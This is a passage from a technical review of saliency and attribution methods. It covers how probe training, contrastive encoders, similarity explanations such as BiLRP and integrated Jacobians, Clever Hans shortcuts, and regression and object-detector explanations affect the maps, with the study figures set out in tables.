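Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, measured how much the training of the probe changes the maps. They froze ResNet-50 encoders trained in five ways: with labels, with captions (CLIP), and with the self-supervised methods MoCo v2, BYOL and DINO. On each encoder they trained one linear probe with ordinary cross-entropy, which compares the classes through the softmax, and another with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. For an image of class c, the binary loss is

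−log σ(z_c) − the sum over the other classes k of log(1 − σ(z_k)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Their main test uses a grid of nine photographs, each of a different class, and explains the logit of each class in turn. The score is the share of the map's positive values that falls on the photograph of that class, so an even map scores 11%. The table shows the results for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

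| Encoder | Ordinary cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 9% | 32% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |

The two probes' classification accuracy differed by less than one percentage point for the first four encoders. Gairola and colleagues were surprised by the size of the effect because a linear probe can only take weighted sums of the encoder's outputs. They conclude that how the probe is trained affects the maps more than how the encoder is trained.

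Gairola and colleagues suspect the cause is that the same function can be added to every logit without changing the softmax output, a freedom described by Srinivas and Fleuret. Here, adding one vector to the weights of every class has this effect. They constructed two probes that make identical predictions but whose LRP maps for "bighorn" scored 65.7% and 11.9%. Binary cross-entropy removes this freedom because raising all the logits together increases the loss for the absent classes.

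If the right photograph adds 4 to a logit and its neighbour subtracts 1, all the positive contribution is in the right place and the score is 100%. A shared term that adds 5 for each photograph changes the contributions to 9 and 4, which lowers the score to 69%. As before, explaining the difference between two logits cancels the shared term without retraining. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, do this for pairs of closely related cell types, using probes on frozen models of gene activity and maps that score genes instead of pixels.

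The constructed probes show that a shared term can ruin a map, but they do not show that ordinary training produces a large shared term. Under cross-entropy, the gradient for the weights of class k is (p_k − t_k)f(x), where p_k is the predicted probability of class k and t_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the average weight vector. Gairola and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately, so the average could change, but they do not report by how much.

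Binary cross-entropy may also help because it ties a logit of zero to a probability of ½. Almost every class is absent from any given photograph, so the probe has to learn negative logits for most images. Regions without the class may then contribute negatively, and the grid score counts only positive values. Subtracting the average weight vector from every class's weights in the ordinary probes would show how much of the gain comes from the shift alone.

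Integrated Gradients and LIME also improved. On standard self-supervised encoders, Grad-CAM did not improve consistently, and its maps became more spread out for MoCo v2 and BYOL. This is hard to reconcile with the proposed cause, because Grad-CAM takes its channel weights almost directly from the probe. Gairola and colleagues cite the finding that Grad-CAM often highlights the background in self-supervised networks, which could explain a low score but not why the new loss did not consistently raise it.

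On vision transformers, part of the reported gain cannot come from the probe. Attention rollout multiplies together the attention weights of all the layers. Freezing the encoder fixes those weights, so the map of a given image is the same for every probe. Yet the grid score for attention rollout rose by 0.4 to 4.8 percentage points when the probe was trained with binary cross-entropy. A likely reason is that Gairola and colleagues built the grids separately for each model, from the images it classified most confidently. Differences of a few points in this test therefore mean little, but the gains in the table are 18 to 40 points.

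The evidence that binary cross-entropy makes maps more faithful is weaker than the evidence that it makes them more specific to a class. Gairola and colleagues also removed pixels in order from least to most important, which should affect the prediction little at first if the map is faithful. With standard encoders, the binary probes' predictions were consistently more stable only when LRP was used to rank the pixels.

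### Probes with more than one layer

Gairola and colleagues also trained probes with two and three layers. They recommend B-cos layers, which reduce a unit's output when its input and weights point in different directions. The table compares Integrated Gradients results for a linear probe and a three-layer B-cos probe, both trained with binary cross-entropy.

| Encoder | Accuracy, linear → three layers | Grid score, linear → three layers |
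|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 66.9% → 71.3% | 69% → 83% |
| BYOL | 69.3% → 72.1% | 83% → 85% |
| DINO | 70.6% → 73.1% | 70% → 89% |

Ordinary multi-layer probes also raised accuracy but often lowered the grid score. Gairola and colleagues suggest that B-cos layers are better at extracting class-specific features and rely less on the background.

When the probe has multiple layers, the chain rule uses the probe's gradient at f(x) instead of the fixed vector w of a linear probe. The map then projects the encoder's response onto a direction that changes from image to image, and the probe does more of the computation. This is fine for someone who plans to use the classifier, but it makes the map harder to interpret as a description of the encoder.

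### Probes that rely on the surroundings

A probe can learn a shortcut of its own. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 object concepts on a frozen ResNet-50. They then trained a second set of probes to recognise the first set's false positives, such as photographs without horses that the "horse" probe had classified as horses. The second set never saw an example of their concepts, but their average accuracy was 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The average cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors for the same concept was 0.62. Much of the ordinary probes' accuracy therefore seems to come from things that tend to appear with the object.

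The maps also differed between probes for the same concept. Maps for an ordinary "car" probe often highlighted wheels and stretches of road, while maps for a probe trained to match the car's outline highlighted textures spread over the car. Maps for some "building" probes highlighted an upper corner of the image, perhaps because those probes responded to whether sky was visible there. Training a probe on pooled activations made this less common.

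Even the choice of optimiser affects the classifier's weights. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained on 100 images per concept, with far more activations than images, so many weight vectors could separate the two groups of training images perfectly. They found that Adam gives clearly different weights from methods that converge to the widest margin between the groups.

### Encoders trained with supervised contrastive loss

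Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used probes to compare ways of training the encoder. Supervised contrastive loss trains an encoder to give similar embeddings to images with the same label and dissimilar embeddings to images with different labels. Because this encoder produces no logits, the researchers froze it, trained a linear classifier on it and computed Grad-CAM maps for the predicted class. They compared these maps with those of networks trained with cross-entropy, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50, a 50-class subset of ImageNet in which objects are outlined. The table gives averages over five training runs.

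| Measure | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, contrastive | ImageNet-S50, cross-entropy | ImageNet-S50, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping, Grad-CAM (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Pixel flipping, Eigen-CAM (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Similarity of Grad-CAM maps for two classes | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy | 95.3% | 94.8% | 89.2% | 85.9% |

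(The printed formula for pixel flipping uses the drop in the prediction, for which higher would be better. The text describes the area under the prediction curve, which fits the table.)

The contrastive networks had better pixel-flipping scores on both datasets. On ImageNet-S50, however, their maps for the predicted class and for a randomly chosen class were more alike, so the maps were less useful for explaining why the network predicted one class rather than another. Triplet loss, which also groups embeddings by label, scored 0.32 on CIFAR-10 but 0.19 on ImageNet-S50, slightly worse than cross-entropy.

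Arrighi and colleagues warn that the cross-entropy maps are not necessarily less faithful. Other studies have found that contrastive networks are better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Pixel flipping produces such inputs, so the test may be more reliable on contrastive networks. Arrighi and colleagues also mention that the differences in accuracy may have affected the results.

Eigen-CAM uses neither the classifier nor its gradients, yet its scores improved by similar amounts, which supports this caution. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how quickly each network loses confidence as pixels are removed, regardless of which map is used to select them. Removing pixels in random order would have measured this directly.

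The study also changed both the loss and the way the final layer was trained. The cross-entropy networks learned their final layer together with the encoder, while the contrastive networks learned theirs afterwards. Gairola and colleagues found that the final layer's training alone can change the maps considerably, so a fairer comparison would freeze the cross-entropy encoder too and train a new probe on it.

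In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) trained one encoder to caption bird photographs and another to classify them, then fine-tuned both as classifiers. In maps that combine attention with gradients, 61% of the saliency fell on the background for the caption-trained encoder and 69% for the other. This is evidence that the effect of caption training lasted through fine-tuning, but they computed the maps after fine-tuning had changed both encoders.

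### What many probes can show about the encoder

One probe's map cannot show what an encoder responds to in general, because a different probe could highlight something else. A difference between two probes' maps also does not prove that the probes use different evidence. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) warns of this in equally accurate models, and the two "bighorn" probes, which make identical predictions, are a clear example.

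Agreement across many probes is better evidence about the encoder than a single probe's saliency map. If the maps for probes trained on unrelated tasks and different images all highlight a hospital tag, the tag probably changes the embedding in many directions and is likely to affect the next probe too. The probes need to be varied, because the maps for ten probes trained on the same photographs of wolves in snow may all highlight the snow. The saliency method must also be sensitive to what the probes have learned, and guided backpropagation would show agreement almost regardless of that.

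Averaging saliency maps can hide disagreement between them. *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) averages Grad-CAM maps from five rounds of cross-validation into a consensus map. In such a map, a region that scores 0.4 in every round looks the same as one that scores 1 in two rounds and 0 in the other three. Showing the spread next to the average would distinguish the two cases.

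Probes don't have to be trained at all. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk used 256 fixed random directions to follow how embeddings change during training, and random directions can also be used to make saliency maps. If the entries of w are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, then

the average over w of (w·∂f/∂xᵢ)² = ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖².

The right-hand side is the square of the earlier label-free score, the length of ∂f/∂xᵢ. Fifty random directions with normally distributed entries estimate this square with a typical error of about 20%, using 50 backward passes instead of one for each of the 2,048 coordinates. However, the score weights every direction equally, including those that no later classifier will use, whereas a varied set of trained probes covers the directions that matter for actual tasks.

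## Explaining why two inputs are represented as similar

Many people use an encoder without training a probe. For example, an image search returns the images whose embeddings are closest to the query's, and CLIP matches a photograph to a caption in the same way. The target scalar is then the similarity between two inputs, which depends on the features they share. A map over one input can show where those features are, but not which part of one input matches which part of the other.

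### One score for each pair of features

A linear encoder, f(x) = Wx, shows why. The similarity between x and z is

f(x)·f(z) = the sum over all i and j of xᵢ(WᵀW)ᵢⱼzⱼ,

with one term for each pair of features. The entry (WᵀW)ᵢⱼ is large when features i and j move the embedding in similar directions. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, take this formula as their starting point.

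Gradient times input, with z held fixed, gives feature i the score

xᵢ × the sum over j of (WᵀW)ᵢⱼzⱼ,

which adds up all the pair scores that involve xᵢ. Suppose two photographs each contain a dog (feature 1) and a tree (feature 2), so that x and z are both (1, 1). Encoder A returns the two features unchanged. Encoder B returns the single number (x₁ + x₂)/√2, so it cannot tell dogs from trees.

| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
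|---|---|---|
| Dog in x with dog in z | 1 | ½ |
| Dog in x with tree in z | 0 | ½ |
| Tree in x with dog in z | 0 | ½ |
| Tree in x with tree in z | 1 | ½ |
| Map of either photograph | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The similarity is 2 in both cases and the maps are identical. Only the pair scores reveal that encoder B matches dogs with trees.

CLIP allows even stranger cases because its image and text encoders have different weights. In a linear version, the two encoders could match the word "dog" only with the tree and the word "tree" only with the dog, and the one-sided maps would still be (1, 1).

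### Maps for CLIP with the caption held fixed

If one input is held fixed, the similarity is a function of the other input alone, so all the saliency methods for class scores apply. The resulting map doesn't show which parts of the two inputs match each other, but this loses little information when the fixed input is a one-word caption.

Grad-CAM does badly on CLIP's vision transformer, where the embedding comes from the class token alone. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, work inside the last attention layer instead. The layer's output for the class token, o, is a weighted sum of one vector vᵢ for each patch i. With S for the cosine similarity between image and caption, their map is

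Hᵢ = ReLU(λᵢ × the sum over c of ∂S/∂o_c × vᵢ_c).

If λᵢ were the attention weight, each score before the ReLU would be the patch's share of gradient times input for o. But CLIP concentrates these weights on so few patches that the result looks like a map of the weights. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace them with a looser measure of how well each patch matches the class token, rescaled from 0 to 1. The new map shows more of the object, but its scores no longer add up to a quantity that the network computes.

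They also compute the map with one attention head instead of the model's usual 12, each of which mixes the patches in different proportions. With all 12 heads, the maps highlighted some of the surroundings as well as the named object. The single-head map is tidier, but people use CLIP with 12 heads, so a faithful map may need to include the surroundings.

The table shows results on ImageNet photographs, with the class name as the caption. Zhao and colleagues removed or restored half of the pixels in 100 steps and averaged CLIP's accuracy over the steps. MaskCLIP and CLIPSurgery compare each patch with the caption directly, without gradients.

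| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Peak on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 89% |
| Grad-ECLIP with every λᵢ = 1 | 0.254 | 0.372 | 84% |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 58% |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 40% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | 18% |
| Attention weights | 0.383 | 0.249 | 12% |

Grad-ECLIP does nearly as well without its spatial weights, so most of its advantage comes from the gradients. The comparison doesn't include a random order as a baseline, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how far each one is from chance.

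In a user study, 34 people guessed which of two captions CLIP would score higher for an image. They were right 67.6% of the time without maps and 80.0% with them. Everyone did the round without maps first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

Grad-ECLIP can also score the words of a caption with the image held fixed. For "a dog is playing with frisbee", it highlights "dog" and "frisbee" in the text and both objects in the photograph. Neither map establishes a connection between the word "dog" and the dog in the photograph, though readers will naturally make one.

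### BiLRP

Eberle and colleagues extend the pair scores to nonlinear encoders. The similarity is the sum over the embedding's coordinates m of f_m(x)f_m(z), so its mixed second derivative is a sum of products of first derivatives. Multiplying by the inputs gives the pair score

xᵢzⱼ × ∂²(f(x)·f(z))/∂xᵢ∂zⱼ = the sum over m of (xᵢ × ∂f_m/∂xᵢ) × (zⱼ × ∂f_m/∂zⱼ).

Each bracket is an ordinary gradient-times-input score for one coordinate, and the pair scores inherit the graininess of those maps. BiLRP keeps the structure but uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for the individual maps:

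Rᵢⱼ = the sum over m of LRPᵢ(f_m, x) × LRPⱼ(f_m, z).

An embedding with h coordinates therefore needs 2h relevance maps. Computing these takes far less work than tracking every pair of units through every layer. But the last convolutional features of VGG-16 have 8,192 values for a 128 by 128 pixel image, which would still require 16,384 maps. Eberle and colleagues reduced this to 200 by projecting the features onto 100 random directions. Such a projection also changes the similarity that the scores explain. If the directions are normally distributed, the typical error is 10% to 14% of the product of the two embeddings' lengths.

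BiLRP is complete for ReLU networks whose layers add no constants. The relevance map for each coordinate m then sums to f_m, so the pair scores sum to the similarity f(x)·f(z). As with gradient times input, the implicit baseline is zero.

The LRP rule has a setting, γ, that gives extra weight to positive contributions. With γ = 0, BiLRP is the same as the gradient-based formula. A very large γ would pass back only positive contributions, and Sixt and colleagues found that the maps for different outputs then become almost identical. If all the coordinates had the same map apart from its scale, the pair scores would reduce to one map of x multiplied by one map of z, which would not show which parts of x matched which parts of z.

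Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a task with a known answer. They trained a network to count the matches between two sequences of six digits, then compared the pair scores with the true matches. The agreement was best when γ was small but not zero. The gradient-based formula was less accurate because it introduced spurious negative scores. The test assumes that a network that counts correctly does so by matching equal digits. But digit sequences are isolated points in the input space, so correct answers on them do not determine the gradients.

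BiLRP found some matches between photographs that a person would not expect, such as one between a horse's muzzle and a sheep's head. It also cast doubt on a standard measure of invariance. Neighbouring video frames were four times as similar as frames in general at VGG-16's last convolutional features, which suggests that the features are insensitive to movement. But BiLRP attributed part of this similarity to objects that had not moved, including a corner flag behind a footballer.

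For pairs of portraits, the matches at the last layer were mostly between eyes or noses, while an earlier layer matched more of the face. Eberle and colleagues suspected that the last layer had lost useful detail, so they trained classifiers on both layers. On one collection of faces, accuracy was 62% with the earlier layer and 19% with the last. This fits their suspicion, but the earlier layer also supplies eight times as many values for images of that size, which may explain some of the difference.

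### Integrated Jacobians

Integrated Gradients can take the place of LRP in the same structure. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, developed this for encoders that compare two texts. If g and h are the two encoders (the same one twice, for two texts) and a and b are the inputs, the pair scores are

Aᵢⱼ = the sum over k of IGᵢ(g_k, a) × IGⱼ(h_k, b).

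They average the derivatives along the path and call the resulting table an integrated Jacobian. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that BiLRP also multiplies two such tables but computes their entries differently.

Completeness follows from that of Integrated Gradients. For each coordinate, the scores for a add up to g_k(a) minus its value at the baseline r, and likewise for b with its own baseline s. The sum of all the pair scores is therefore

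(g(a) − g(r))·(h(b) − h(s)),

which equals the similarity g(a)·h(b) if both baselines have embeddings of zero. Otherwise it can be quite different. With g(a) = (3, 4), g(r) = (1, 0), h(b) = (2, 1) and h(s) = (0, 1), the similarity is 10 but the pair scores add up to 4.

Möller and colleagues made the sum exact by changing the encoder, so the explanation describes the adjusted encoder rather than the original. They subtracted the baseline's embedding from every embedding, replaced cosine similarity with the inner product and fine-tuned the resulting model. On a benchmark of sentence pairs, the best adjusted model's rank correlation with the labelled similarities was 0.859, compared with 0.876 for its unadjusted counterpart.

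Scoring tokens at earlier layers takes more computation. At the ninth layer of their best model, the scores summed to within about 0.005 of the prediction with 50 steps along the path. The seventh layer needed 1,000 steps for an error of about 0.002, and for earlier layers the error had not started to converge after 2,500 steps. Most applications therefore score tokens at a late layer, where each token's representation already contains information from the other tokens.

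They also found that the strongest pairs alone do not reliably account for the prediction. The top 5% added up to 77% of it on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Keeping the deviation below 5% required at least 78% of all pairs. BiLRP visualizations usually connect two images with a few bold lines, so they can leave out much of what determined the similarity.

### Matching words to image regions

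*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same lead researcher, applies integrated Jacobians to CLIP. The method leaves the encoders unchanged and assumes that any similarity involving a black image or an empty caption is close to zero. Users can check this assumption by computing those similarities.

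The method scores each pair of word and image patch. Adding up the scores for "dog" produces an image map for that word within the full caption. This is an Integrated Gradients map of u·g(x), where the vector u is the word's contribution to the caption's embedding and serves as the weights of a linear probe.

With OpenAI's CLIP, the peak of the word's map fell inside the object's bounding box 79.0% of the time, compared with 54.6% for Interaction-CAM, a simpler gradient method for pairs of inputs. This test used objects that appear once in a photograph and are named in its caption. Removing the highest-scoring patches first also lowered the similarity faster than the alternatives did, with an area under the curve of 16.3, compared with 20.5 for a random order and 21.0 for Interaction-CAM.

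In photographs with two named objects, the score between a word and the object it named was positive in 97.1% of cases, while the score between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. CLIP therefore seems to lower the similarity between an image and a caption for mismatches as well as raise it for matches. A one-sided map would sum these positive and negative scores.

For a version of CLIP trained on a different dataset, LAION, the peak fell inside the box only 63.3% of the time. Fine-tuning on similar photographs raised this to 83.2%. Moeller and colleagues conclude that the original model connects words and objects less well on unfamiliar data. This conclusion assumes that the maps are equally faithful before and after fine-tuning, which localisation cannot show.

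Changing the captions gives better evidence than removal tests, which create strange inputs. Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in each caption with another plausible one. The similarity between image and caption fell in 95.2% of cases on one collection and 89.1% on another. The score between the replaced word and the original object's bounding box fell in 95.2% and 74.1% of cases, respectively. The researchers still caution that their scores are not guaranteed to be faithful.

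### From shared marks to wrong diagnoses

Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to find the encoder shortcuts described in the first section. They call these shortcuts Clever Hans effects, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from its handler (*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*). The figures below are from the 2024 preprint of the study, which later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to the research institute BIFOLD.

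A linear classifier can directly inherit PubMedCLIP's reliance on text-like marks. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a support vector machine, whose output can be written as

θ + the sum over training images n of αₙ × f(x)·f(xₙ),

where θ and the weights αₙ come from training. A mark that makes a new X-ray more similar to the positive training images therefore raises its score for COVID-19.

LRP maps of the classifier also highlighted annotations, which in negative X-rays were mostly in the upper right corner. Of the 2,720 negative training images, 2,552 came from the US National Institutes of Health, and their annotations differed from those in the COVID-19 collection. This difference could explain the classifier's 40% false positive rate on that collection.

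That rate is imprecise because the test set had only 25 such scans, of which the classifier got 10 wrong. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 61%. All the positive scans also came from the COVID-19 collection, so any trace of the source, not just text, would have helped the classifier. Erasing the marks and retesting the classifier would separate these explanations, but the experiments did not include this.

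### Testing the shortcuts with changed images

For everyday photographs, the researchers did change the data, using the pasted logos and selected fish images mentioned earlier. The table compares those accuracies with the results for the other encoders, for a supervised network, and for fish images without people.

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
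|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The logo result is convincing because the other encoders serve as a control. They were given the same altered images and lost at most 0.6 percentage points, so the logo did not simply make the photographs harder to classify. CLIP's errors were also the kind the map predicted. On the images with logos, 55.1% of them were trucks misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders.

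The fish result is harder to interpret. SimCLR did about as badly without people as with them, and the supervised network did worse without them. Kauffmann and colleagues also rebalanced the species in the images with people, so the comparison with the original accuracy mixes two changes. The errors are better evidence. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins misclassified images with people, they predicted one of the six species most often photographed with people more than 70% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network.

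The researchers conclude that such shortcuts come more from the training method than from the data. The differences between encoders on the same photographs support this, but CLIP was also trained on different images than SimCLR and Barlow Twins were.

They then repaired CLIP by removing the feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text. With five maps removed, accuracy was 85.2% on the original trucks and 85.0% on those with logos. Removing just one map raised accuracy with logos to 83.8%, while removing 20 lowered accuracy to 81.2% on both sets. Repairing the encoder can help every classifier that later uses it, but the repair would probably harm tasks that require reading text.

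### A defect detector that relied on fine detail

Factories rarely have enough examples of defects to train a classifier, so they often use anomaly detectors, which flag images unlike normal ones. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector, D2Neighbors, that scores an image by its squared pixel-by-pixel distance to the most similar normal images. They chose the five of 15 product categories on which it worked well.

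The squared distance is a sum over pixels, so it is easy to map. The researchers also rewrote each image as a sum of wave patterns and converted it back, which leaves the score unchanged but lets them divide it by spatial frequency as well as by pixel. The maps mostly highlighted the defects, but some of the score came from the background. Dividing the score by frequency showed that this part came from fine detail such as wood grain.

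This suggested that the detector would depend on image sharpness. The researchers tested this by switching to a better resizing program, which smooths out the jagged detail that the original left behind. The share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%, even though image quality had improved. With less fine detail, the images were closer to the normal examples, so many defective products fell below the detector's threshold.

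The table gives the F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. PatchCore is a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a pretrained network. The repair blurs every image before it reaches the detector, both in training and in use.

| Detector | Original resizing | New resizing | New resizing, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
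| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The recovery supports the explanation drawn from the maps, because the blur removes little except fine detail. But if a product's defects are visible only in fine detail, the same blur would hide them from the detector.

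## Explaining outputs that are not classes: quantities, boxes, masks and text

A classifier's logit already implies a comparison, since a high score for "dog" counts for "dog" and against the other classes. It is also a single number, so a removal test can record how far it falls. Networks that estimate a quantity, draw boxes, label every pixel or write text lack the built-in comparison, the single number, or both. An anomaly score is easier to explain because it already compares the image with normal ones. For the other outputs, as with embeddings, the user has to choose a scalar target and state what it is compared with, and any test of the map has to measure that same target.

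| Output | Target scalar | What the user must choose | What a removal test should record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The prediction minus a reference value | The reference value and an input that has it | The change in the prediction |
| Box | A class score or the position of one edge | The box, and which direction counts as "more" | The same score or edge for the same box |
| Mask | The sum of a class's logits over some pixels | The pixels | The same sum over the same pixels |
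| Text | The log-probability of a token or an answer | The tokens, and the earlier text to hold fixed | The log-probability of the same tokens |

### Quantities: 37 rather than what?

Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) argue in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that a user who asks for an explanation of a predicted quantity should include a reference value in the question. For example, if a network estimates from a photograph that someone is 37 years old, the user could ask, "why 37 rather than 30?"

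Suppose a network predicts age as 20 + w + g, where w and g are the years it adds for wrinkles and grey hair. In this photograph, w is 12 and g is 5. The table compares this face with three others.

| Reference face | Its predicted age | Score for wrinkles | Score for grey hair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 8, g = 2 | 30 | +4 | +3 | +7 |
| w = 2, g = 8 | 30 | +10 | −3 | +7 |
| w = 20, g = 10 | 50 | −8 | −5 | −13 |

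The wrinkles count as evidence of age when the reference age is 30 and as evidence of youth when it is 50. The reference age alone does not settle the explanation, because grey hair gets opposite signs with two different reference faces that the network predicts to be 30. Letzgus and colleagues suggest averaging over many reference inputs, which reduces this problem but takes more computation.

Subtracting a reference value of 30 from the network's output does not change the gradient map, because the gradient of a constant is zero. Integrated Gradients can account for the reference value if the network predicts 30 for the baseline image.

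Grad-CAM doesn't let the user choose the comparison. In a network with the CAM design, the cells of the map before the ReLU add up to the prediction minus the bias. If the predicted age is 37 and the bias is 30, the map explains why the prediction is 37 rather than 30. The positive cells might add 15 years and the negative ones subtract 8. Grad-CAM's ReLU keeps only the positive cells, so the map would hide everything that makes the face look young.

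Letzgus and colleagues build the reference into layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) by rewriting the network's last layer. If that layer computes a weighted sum of activations aⱼ, they explain only min(aⱼ, t) from each activation, and choose t so that the remainder accounts for the reference value. This keeps large activations, which tend to represent coarse effects, from dominating the explanation.

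They illustrate the idea with an auction in which two people bid 1,100 and 900. Against a reference of zero, both bidders share the credit for the price of 1,100. If the seller wants to know why the price is above 1,000, all the credit should go to the first bidder. A network can compute the higher bid as half the sum of the bids plus half their difference, which is 1,000 + 100. With a reference of 1,000, t is 100 and each of the two units contributes 50, so the difference, which favours the first bidder, supplies half of the explained amount instead of one eleventh. That is closer to the right answer, but the sum of the bids still gets some credit.

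Letzgus and colleagues also applied the method to a network that estimates age from faces. When they explained its estimate for a 96-year-old relative to a reference age of 10, all the facial features had positive scores. When they raised the reference to 80, the positive scores were mainly around the eyes. In a baby's photograph, the hat became more important as the reference age rose, perhaps because the network associated the hat with white hair. The locations of the scores are less certain than their totals, because the convolutional layers used the positive-only kind of LRP rule that Sixt and colleagues criticised.

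Their alternative is to retrain the network to predict the difference from the reference. They did this for a network that predicts the energy of molecules, and the average error stayed about the same (0.017 electronvolts before retraining and 0.015 after). But when they stretched one bond in a molecule, the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained one predicted 2.46. A map of the retrained network therefore may not explain the original.

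### A removal test for a pulse

Removal tests need adapting too. Chen and Nordling (2026), in *Explaining RhythmFormer*, studied a transformer that estimates a person's pulse from slight colour changes in a video of the face. It outputs a waveform, so there is no class confidence whose drop could be measured. Instead, they masked groups of pixels and measured the mean absolute error between the waveforms predicted before and after masking. They chose not to compare the waveforms with the true pulse because the test should show what the network relies on, not whether its predictions are correct.

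They sorted the pixels into eight groups by score and masked one group at a time. For each pair of groups, they checked whether masking the higher-scoring one changed the waveform more. The resulting coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Its median was 0.84 or 0.85 for three methods that use only attention weights and 0.92 for Beyond Intuition, which combines attention with integrated gradients. Across 141 clips, the coefficient did not correlate significantly with heart-rate error, so it seems to measure something other than accuracy.

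One clip had a coefficient of −0.53 for Beyond Intuition. The person in it rubbed an eye during 6 of the 160 frames, and replacing those frames raised the coefficient to 0.76.

The test and the maps have slightly different targets. Beyond Intuition uses gradients of a loss, whereas the test measures how far the waveform moves in any direction. Halving the waveform's height while keeping its rhythm also moves it a long way, but doesn't change the heart rate, which is what a doctor would read from it. The heart rate itself is a poor target for gradients because it is calculated as the frequency with the most power, and a tiny change to the video usually doesn't change which frequency that is.

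### Boxes: five maps and a search

An object detector proposes many boxes, each with class scores and four numbers that give the positions of its edges. Grad-CAM uses one weight per channel for the whole image, so its map for one detected person tends to highlight everyone in the image. *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) instead smooths the gradients over nearby positions, then multiplies each activation by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does. In a user study with crowd scenes, participants correctly identified the detected person from 94.0% of ODAM's maps and 14.2% of Grad-CAM's.

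Each edge of a bounding box has its own saliency map. One detector that Zhao and Chan studied predicts the distance from a central point to each edge, so a ReLU keeps the features that move the edge outwards, which are often at the outer parts of the object. Reversing the sign of the gradient shows the features that move the edge inwards.

The result also depends on whether the edge is expressed as a distance or as an image coordinate. *DExT* (2022), a toolkit for explaining detectors, converts the detector's box outputs to image coordinates before computing gradients. Suppose the central point is at x = 100 and the left edge is 40 pixels away, at x = 60. A feature that adds 5 pixels to the distance lowers the edge's coordinate to x = 55. A map with a ReLU would show this feature if the target is the distance and hide it if the target is the coordinate.

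After scoring the boxes, the detector removes duplicates by discarding any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one. If two such boxes score 0.80 and 0.79, it discards the second. A saliency map of the second box's score cannot show why, because the removal also depended on the first box's score. The difference between the two scores would be a better target for the map.

Masking causes a further complication, since the explained box may no longer be among the proposals. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, look for the best match and use its score:

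the maximum over new proposals of (overlap with the original box) × (cosine similarity of the class probabilities).

The overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Cosine similarity ignores the overall scale of the probabilities, so for a detector that scores each class separately, a drop from (0.9, 0.09) to (0.09, 0.009) leaves the result at 1 if the box stays the same. A removal test based on this formula would not register the detector's loss of confidence.

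The class similarity is also uninformative when there is only one class. Zhao and Chan say this is why D-RISE, a random-masking method that uses similar matching, did badly on crowds of people. The peak of its map fell inside the correct person's box only 1.5% of the time, compared with 95.5% for ODAM.

### Randomisation tests on detectors

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the randomisation tests described earlier to three detectors. They randomised the weights from the last layers backwards and compared maps for both the class score and the box coordinates. They tested guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad versions of both.

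On the detector EfficientDet-D0, the guided backpropagation maps changed clearly, although the method is known for failing this test on classifiers. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs at which to block negative signals, so the method computes the plain gradient, and its SmoothGrad version becomes ordinary SmoothGrad. Their success here therefore doesn't show how guided backpropagation performs on networks with ReLUs.

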